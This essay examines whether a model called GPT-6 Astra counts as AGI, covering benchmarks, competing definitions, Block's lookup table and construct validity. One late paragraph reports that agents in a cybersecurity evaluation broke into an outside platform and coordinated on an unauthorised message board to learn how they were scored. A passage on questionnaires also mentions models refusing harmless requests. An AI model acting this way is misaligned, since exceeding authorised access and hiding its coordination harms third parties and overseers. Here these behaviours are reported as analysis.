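Astra scored close to the maximum on the mathematics benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3 it was more efficient than most people, though its overall score was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software used with it. Its results for computer work were good but well short of complete. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only earlier models. It's reasonable to guess that a stronger successor would do at least as well, but nobody had checked, and training a model to be a useful assistant may make it worse at passing for a person.

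None of the benchmarks in the middle of the table has a pass mark for AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* praises the model's ability to turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence. He suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test.

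On 8 September, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with the whole achievement. The charter's plural "systems" might let OpenAI count its models' abilities together, but a definition that requires one system to have all the abilities would not.

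### Eight tasks out of ten

One test on the society's list does have a pass mark. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. None of the tasks requires a body, unlike Marcus's earlier test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

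When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that he would like to see it attempt the ten tasks and that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, according to a post reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. One of the tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. Astra did something very close to this for Navier–Stokes a few days later. One proof doesn't complete the task, but it makes the claim that no AI has succeeded at any of the ten harder to defend.

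Marcus also answered Huang, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester turned the complaint on Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It argued that he had helped write the definition behind the AGI Score but was now using the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism of the tasks is fair for three of them, which call for a book of Pulitzer quality, a screenplay of Oscar quality and a scientific discovery of Nobel quality, with little or no human help. Hardly anybody can do one of these. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still fail, because the pass mark is eight.

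The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage published their list about twenty months before Astra existed and so can't have chosen the tasks to exclude it. But Marcus does have more than one standard, so whether Astra is AGI "according to Marcus" depends on which one is applied.

One reason is that many people have raised the level of skill they expect from AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence, whereas he treats generality and skill as separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Astra easily meets his standard, as did far weaker models. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The two could therefore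 disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed on everything it does.

### What freelance work can show

Judging a system by the charter's definition requires evidence about jobs, and puzzles and examinations provide little. The best evidence so far comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. An agent gets the original brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as what the professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

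The index tests agents on complete pieces of work that somebody had paid for. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same results give about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang had in mind, which means it failed on nearly four projects in five. Fable 5.2 roughly doubled that score two months later.

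A score of 41.3% is less than "most", but even 60% wouldn't show whether a system meets the charter's definition, because the projects come from only one part of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work done in a team, such as project management. Nursing, construction and most sales work are also missing. In many jobs the hard part is finding out what the client wants, but here the agent starts with a written brief. Each project also counts equally toward the score, whether it paid $50 or $5,000, so the score doesn't measure the share of economic value even within freelancing.

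A client who hires an agent that succeeds on two jobs in five also has to work out which two succeeded. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, the agent saves the client little time.

Some of the gaps could mean that the index understates what AI can do. It measures only whether the work is at least as good as the professional's, not whether it is faster or cheaper. A group of models could also score higher than any of its members if each succeeds on different projects. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence that AI is quickly taking on more paid work. Whether this amounts to "most economically valuable work" still depends on choices that the charter leaves open.

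### One claim, several families of definition

Aguilera Briones (2026), in the preprint *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, set out to show how much depends on such choices. The preprint's framework, DAF-AGI, groups definitions by what they count as achieving AGI. Aguilera Briones then tests against each group the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones assembled this claim from arguments made between 2023 and 2025 and doesn't attribute the exact wording to anyone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts do not cover Astra.

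| Family of definition | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks better than people | AGI, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Replacing human work | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Position on a grid of breadth and skill | "Emerging", so not there yet |
| Psychological (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A full profile of human abilities | Not AGI, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
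| Learning (Chollet) | Picking up new skills efficiently | Not AGI; the best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles |
| Sceptical (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | Nothing; they reject a single threshold | No verdict |

Only one row has a "yes", and its claim sounds stronger than it is. The claim takes its comparison group, the well-educated adult, from the psychological definition, but takes its scoring rule from the performance family, where doing better on *many* tasks is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match the adult across the whole profile. Someone who hears "better than a well-educated adult" may assume that the system has met this harder standard.

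The "no" verdict in the learning row is based on a 24% score on ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the harder successor remove that reason, but they don't justify a "yes", because ARC Prize itself doesn't treat a full score as proof.

Aguilera Briones also graded each family, apart from the sceptical one, as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether the definition leads to a test with an agreed outcome and whether the threshold stays fixed over time. No family got the top grade on all five. These grades deserve some caution, because a single author chose the definitions, sorted them into families, checked the sorting by grouping them a second time, did all the scoring and wrote the claim. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and asks for independent scorers, who might well disagree with some of the grades. For example, the psychological definition gets a "high" for leading to a test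 on which competent people would agree, yet Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may give the same model different scores.

The main result holds despite these doubts because it doesn't depend on the grades. Anyone can apply the definitions to the same evidence and see that the answers differ.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

If better evidence won't settle whether a system is AGI, the disagreement may come from the concept itself. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, including art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People argue endlessly over what counts as democratic, with good reasons on several sides, and a dictionary doesn't help because they are arguing about what is worth having.

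Gallie set conditions that a quarrel over a word must meet to qualify. The concept must name something that people value, that has several parts they can rank differently, and that can change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the word. He added that the rivals must look back to a shared original example, and that their competition should help sustain or develop what that example achieved. Without a shared example, they might be using one word for two different things, as when one person uses "bank" to mean the side of a river and another to mean a place to keep money.

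Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in AGI but does not decide whether it has a shared example. The AGI Score illustrates the internal complexity, because its total depends on how much weight each ability gets. The concept is also open, since test designers keep revising what they require.

Other conditions fit AGI less well. Gallie's disputes are over something all sides value, and OpenAI does value AGI, but Gubrud coined the term to describe a military danger. Most definitions start from the human mind as a shared example and differ over which of its features matter, which is roughly the pattern Gallie had in mind. Legg and Hutter's formula, however, makes no reference to people. Each side in Gallie's disputes also insists that its own use is the correct one, whereas Brockman is ready to let everyone decide for themselves.

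So AGI is at best a partial fit. Gallie thought the disputes he described had no natural end, but the dispute about AGI could have one. If a system got full marks on the AGI Score, did nearly every paid job better than the people who now do it, and learned new skills from as few examples as a person needs, nearly everyone who defines AGI by what a system does or learns would accept it. The remaining objectors would mainly be those who require consciousness or some other inner property. The verdicts conflict now because today's systems are very good at some of the things the definitions require and poor at others, so a different system might resolve the conflict, though more evidence about Astra won't.

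### Driving to the Bay Area

Defenders of the term give a similar reply, that many useful words have no precise boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, as seen by somebody setting out by car from Los Angeles. People disagree about which towns belong to it, but the driver doesn't need to know until they arrive, because every version of the border is hundreds of miles to the north.

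The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a term without a definition is meaningless. In 2005 a researcher could say that no machine was anywhere near AGI and be right under almost any definition. Someone can still say that Astra is closer to AGI than GPT-4 was. Knowing whether systems are getting closer is enough for much planning, including deciding what to study and what to worry about.

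The Bay Area analogy works less well for the autumn of 2026. Irving himself says borders matter on arrival, and Brockman and Huang were announcing an arrival. The analogy also assumes that all versions of the destination lie in the same direction. The possible borders of the Bay Area are a few miles apart, but a definition based on paid work and one based on efficient learning can lead research in different directions. A company could cover more and more jobs by training on examples of each, yet make little progress towards a system that learns a new job from a short explanation.

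Contracts and laws need more than a rough direction. If a payment falls due or a rule takes effect when AGI arrives, the people bound by it need an exact threshold, or at least somebody with the authority to decide. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a loose term can help people coordinate but can't provide a public verdict that triggers rights and duties. For a rule meant to give early warning of danger, however, it can be sensible to set the threshold low and accept some false alarms.

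## Whether the right behaviour shows intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, the comparison group, the scoring rule and the test conditions, someone could still deny that a system that passed was intelligent, because very different processes can produce the same answers. A pupil who has memorised the answer key gets the same mark as one who can do the sums. This objection is nearly as old as Turing's game, and it concerns the last part of a behavioural definition, the step from performance to intelligence.

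### Block's look-up table

The best-known version of the objection describes a machine that nobody could build. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy mentioned such a machine in passing in 1956. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worked the idea out in full. His machine has to hold a typed conversation for an hour, and it works like this:

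1. English has a limited number of words and people can only type so fast, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence, B.
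4. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can answer even a surprising question, because its list already includes every question that a person could type in the time allowed. McDermott adds that the list would need to store typing delays, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The programmers would need a longer list for a two-hour test, but no new ideas.

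Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant, but once we find out how he does it, we can't judge his chess ability from it.

Block had first worked out the strongest behavioural definition of intelligence he could. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make, and it doesn't depend on a judge, who might be gullible. The lookup table has this capacity in full for a test of the set length, so Block concluded that even perfect behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how the replies are produced.

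Block's argument rules out only one very simple process, so a machine could still be intelligent without thinking as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason.

In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so successfully that people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The person understands none of it. Searle draws the more sweeping conclusion that running a program can never be enough for understanding, however good the program is. Block disagrees. He thinks a symbol-manipulating system could be intelligent if its internal states caused one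 another in the way that our mental states do. If Block is right, we have to look inside an LLM to judge whether it is intelligent, whereas if Searle is right, we already know that running its program doesn't give it understanding.

### How big the table would have to be

Block roughly estimated the table's size. He assumed 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

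The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. He took a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and an information content of 5 bits a word, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. After t seconds there are 2^(16.7t) possible conversations, and even a very efficient table needs at least one bit for each. The longest test it can pass is therefore:

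t = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

Every extra second of the test multiplies the required storage by about 100,000, so adding storage helps very little. Shieber first calculated that a machine filling the universe, with one bit stored in every Planck volume (a region about 10^−35 metres across), would last 37 seconds. But signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. When he required them to arrive during the test, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

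An LLM with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By the same formula, a conversation table of that size would cover only 2.6 seconds of conversation, or about nine words. A model that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the user brings up must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

A more realistic worry is that a machine could be combining a smaller memory with tricks. Block suggested such a hybrid, and pointed to Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's remarks into questions. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long if they set out to test it.

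Block answered the objection about size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, one imaginable counterexample refutes the definition, just as a definition of "life" that included paper clips would be wrong. This reply works against definitions, but it does not show that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. We can rightly conclude from footprints in fresh snow that somebody walked there, even though the footprints don't logically entail it, since a prankster could have lowered a pair of boots from a helicopter. Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing only needed his claim to be true in the actual world. In a shorter paper, Shieber also accepts that passing a Turing test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can reveal whatever else intelligence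 requires.

McDermott goes further and questions whether the table is stupid at all. Suppose scientists build a working computer model of a mind. Programmers often speed up software by working out results in advance and storing them. If they did this to the whole model, they would end up with a table like Block's, except that nobody would have made up Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argues that we should grant this table whatever mental states we would grant the original model. This is hard to accept, because we could also say that the thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table and that the table only replays it. But the example shows that "the intelligence belongs to the programmers" can't be the whole explanation. Block also argues that looking things up is too elementary a process to count as intelligent, so even a table that came about by cosmic accident would be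 unintelligent.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues used behavioural evidence to argue that LLMs already had general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They started from the common short definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Their main argument extends Turing's point that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and the problems they solve. They argued that no single test is conclusive, but that the evidence accumulates.

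This is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for all the evidence, although others remain possible. Doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms in this way. Block's table doesn't refute this argument, because Chen and colleagues need to show only that intelligence explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do, not that behaviour guarantees intelligence.

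Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, where all four authors work, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In March 2025, another team at the university found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second tier is expert work, such as performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

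They answered many objections by finding a person with the same limitation. They compared LLMs' tendency to make things up with people's false memories. They answered the objection that LLMs have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Another objection was that LLMs need far more data than a child does, and their reply was that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. The chess example would not persuade anyone who defines intelligence in terms of learning.

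Chen and colleagues called it "anthropocentric bias" to require a body for intelligence, since people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien who communicated by radio. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it measures a system against the tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien may be intelligent and still not be an AGI. Story distinguishes two senses of "intelligence", the human range of abilities and something broader that an alien could have, and argues that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but their short definition leaves that open. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes a similar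 slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which has overtones of superintelligence.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of the role it plays in causing other states and behaviour. But a functionalist can consider more than outward behaviour, and so can agree that Block's table has no mind, because it has no beliefs or desires that affect one another. Chen and colleagues come closer to pure behaviourism. They hold that a system has a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, if it can say what would happen if circumstances were different. This treats giving the right answers as enough to establish an inner property, which Searle disputes.

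Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied directly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a response they published in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking ever better statistical approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. They argue that the behaviour isn't good enough, because models do well on benchmarks, which companies can train for, but become unreliable when conditions change. They also argue that even good behaviour wouldn't be enough to show intelligence, because the process behind it may lack judgement.

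Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their first complaint by appealing to the original meaning of AGI and citing Legg and Hutter. This helps them on breadth but not with the second complaint, because Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how the agent earns its rewards. To support the second, they describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did so with pictures they had never seen. They say, fairly, that this doesn't show flexible reasoning. But we would need to give a pigeon harder tasks to find out what else it can do, so the example is as much an argument for better tests of behaviour as against relying on such tests.

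### A study of judging news sources

The reply's most concrete evidence comes from Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against set criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites.

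The models did almost as well without the pages. On a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may be drawing on associations from training. That is likely, although a person who knows a newspaper's reputation can also rate it without opening it.

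In a second experiment, 50 volunteers without relevant training each judged six Italian news sites. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure on the 27 sites they could access. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and then decided whether the site was reliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to openness about who owns the site, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and good writing. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers called reliable. The volunteers' judgements matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance.

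The reply needs a clear case of people and models reaching the same answers in different ways, and this study doesn't provide one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that its models often matched the human evaluators' final classifications, while the humans lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed. But the volunteers had to answer yes or no about every site, and the study's main text reports no measure of confidence. The models agreed closely with NewsGuard's professionals, who did not take part in the second experiment. When people and models did follow the same procedure, their answers differed widely.

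The interpretation also goes further than the data. Loru and colleagues say that volunteers who rank factual accuracy first are probably deliberating, but they attribute the same choice in models to word associations. They may be right, but a shared first choice doesn't show that the processes behind it differ. Their evidence about the models' processes is all behavioural, consisting of answers, keywords and rankings, and nobody examined the models' internal workings. The study is useful mainly as an example of a well-designed behavioural test uncovering differences that an accuracy score hides.

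### Why it matters how a system was made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but says the inference should use everything we know. We know that other people have human brains, and from our own case we know roughly what goes with having one. We also know that engineers built LLMs, and how. Maudlin compares this to judging whether an apple in a shop grew on a tree. A glance is normally enough, but not if we learn that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. He would more readily infer intelligence from the same behaviour in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

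This is a good answer to the claim that using different standards for people and machines is mere bias. Probability theory shows how it works. The odds that a system is intelligent, after we see its behaviour, are:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if intelligent / chance of the behaviour if not)

A fair observer can reach different verdicts on a person and a machine that behave alike. To take invented numbers, suppose we start with odds of 1 to 10 that a machine is intelligent, and it does something 20 times as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one. The odds become 20 to 10, or a probability of about 67%. If we then learn that its makers trained it on thousands of examples of that task, we might judge the behaviour only twice as likely from an intelligent system, which gives odds of 2 to 10, or about 17%. For a person with starting odds of 99 to 1,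 the same behaviour makes little difference because we were already nearly certain.

Maudlin goes too far in a later comment, where he says LLMs have shown that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs needn't be larger than the visible universe. That assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question under dispute. Knowing how LLMs were made also weakens some evidence of their intelligence more than other evidence. Companies train them on human writing, so we should expect them to sound like people whether or not they understand anything, which makes fluent conversation weak evidence. A correct solution to a problem that no human had solved is much stronger evidence, because the training text contained no solution to imitate.

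### Long tasks and original mathematics

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2026, LLMs "struggle with long-horizon reasoning", lack persistent goals and depend heavily on people to set up and correct their work. They also played down the first AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the proofs came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

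Later results count against the mathematical claims. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had cited Tao in support of their view of the Erdős proofs.

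On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The problem had not stayed open through neglect, and the work is hard to describe as short-horizon reasoning. The same goes for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

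The critics can still say that the models recombined known techniques. A computer check shows that a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure how original the ideas are. But human mathematicians also build on known techniques, so critics who make this objection should say what would make a proof new, because otherwise no result could count against their claim.

The point about human help is stronger. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician working with Claude, and only indirectly about Claude alone. Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

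Models have also pursued aims that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on a message board they were not supposed to have. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models show no autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, though the agents' goal lasted for only one evaluation and people's goals can last much longer.

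The complaint that LLMs are unreliable has held up best. Systems can recover from mistakes unusually easily in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects wrong attempts and the system can try again. Most work has no such checker. Claude Fable 5.2, the best performer on the Remote Labor Index, still failed on nearly three in five freelance projects. That gap could close as the others did, so it is weak evidence that LLMs are the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent.

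### Objections that no test result would answer

Searle's argument would still apply to a future system that did every human task flawlessly, because it already allows for perfect behaviour. Story's objection would still be a fair criticism of the reasoning in the *Nature* comment, but it would matter less in practice, since such a system would have the human range of abilities as well as whatever an alien might have. Maudlin's point would also remain valid, but it would be weaker if the system kept doing things its makers could not have trained it to copy.

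The remaining argument is that LLMs work differently from humans and so can't be intelligent. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, lists seven differences: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. It describes LLMs as systems that complete patterns and don't form beliefs. But Block's Martians show that such differences alone don't rule out intelligence, so the critics also have to explain why intelligence requires the human version of each item.

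A system that can't reason about causes or notice its own errors lacks something that most people would include in intelligence, but these failings show up in behaviour, so a good enough test would find them. A lack of experience or motivation may not show up in behaviour, but it is much less obvious that intelligence needs either. The critics need to identify a process that is essential to intelligence and that a system could lack while still passing every practical test. Block thought that it had to do with the "richness" of the processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admitted that he could not say much more. His lookup table clearly lacks it. To show that an LLM lacks it too, someone would have to define it and then look for it inside the model.

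## Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Someone can accept behaviour as good evidence of intelligence and still doubt what a particular test score means. Testers infer how someone will behave in general from a small sample, perhaps an hour of puzzles. For people, a century of research supports those inferences. Adults who reason well usually have good working memories too, and people who pass a bar exam rarely cite court cases that don't exist. For a machine, researchers need new evidence that scores on different tests correlate and that they predict what the machine will do elsewhere.

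Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, and a test meant to measure it may measure something else. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of how to rule this out. On Denny Borsboom's account, the trait must exist in the test-taker, and differences in the trait must cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced the idea in 1955, define a trait by its relations to other traits. For instance, a reasoning score should rise with working memory and be only weakly related to emotional intelligence.

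Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's account suits LLMs best. Researchers studying the internals of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks like addition, but nothing they can confidently identify as reasoning, so Borsboom's condition is hard to meet. Correlations are easier to check, because researchers can run as many tests as they like on the same model.

### Population mismatch and construct mismatch

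Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that human tests can mislead when an LLM takes them, just as a heart-rate monitor can mislead when it is put on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

There are two reasons to doubt that human tests measure the same abilities in LLMs. The first is population mismatch. Test designers try out questions on a sample of the people they want to measure, check which answers rise and fall together, drop the questions that don't fit, and repeat. The scores therefore have a known meaning only for that population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, which doesn't include LLMs. Designers could address this by recalibrating the test on a sample of AI systems. The second,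 more fundamental reason is construct mismatch. Human traits describe regularities in the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, and LLMs may differ from one another in quite different ways. Designers would first have to work out what to measure.

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test works alike in two groups. They model the answer to each question as:

X = α + λξ + ε

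- X is the score on the question.
- ξ is the person's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe.
- λ is the "loading", or how strongly the trait affects the answer.
- α is a constant, and ε is everything else that affects the answer.

If X and ξ both have a variance of 1, a loading of 0.6 means the trait explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in answers. A test has "measurement invariance" if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can't observe the trait, so they estimate the loadings in each group and compare them.

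A similar average score can't replace this check, because a model could get one even if its answers don't depend on what the questions say. Personality questionnaires often pair opposite statements, such as "is talkative" and "is quiet", and reverse the scoring of one. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the first and, after reversal, 2 on the second. Its average is 3, which is close to the human average on many traits.

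### Personality questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-question personality test 100 times. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The researchers had to drop 18 questions from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

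The obvious weakness is that this treats 100 runs of one model as 100 individuals. Asking one person the same question 100 times would tell us little about how people differ. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that the human pattern was also absent when researchers created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to answer as various characters.

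Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for, rather than about human traits. Contreras asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each model then wrote 100 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three LLMs rated all of them.

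People and LLM judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored as far less guarded than the average model on its self-reports, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. The questionnaire had passed the usual checks of internal consistency, so those checks don't show that a test predicts behaviour. Contreras built the questionnaire around LLM behaviour, so borrowed human concepts can't fully explain why it failed.

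None of this settles whether ability tests measure the same abilities in machines. Personality questionnaires rely on a model's description of itself, which can be false, whereas ability tests require the model to perform a task. A model that gets new arithmetic problems right can do problems of that kind, but it is unclear how much further we can generalise.

### Ability tests and model size

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor. LLMs' benchmark scores also tend to rise and fall together, but this may be because larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything, so it is weak evidence that LLMs have a general factor too. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age.

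*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found this problem in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The statistical method that psychologists use for people produced one dominant factor, which seemed to be a stand-in for a language model's size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities and measurement error determine scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

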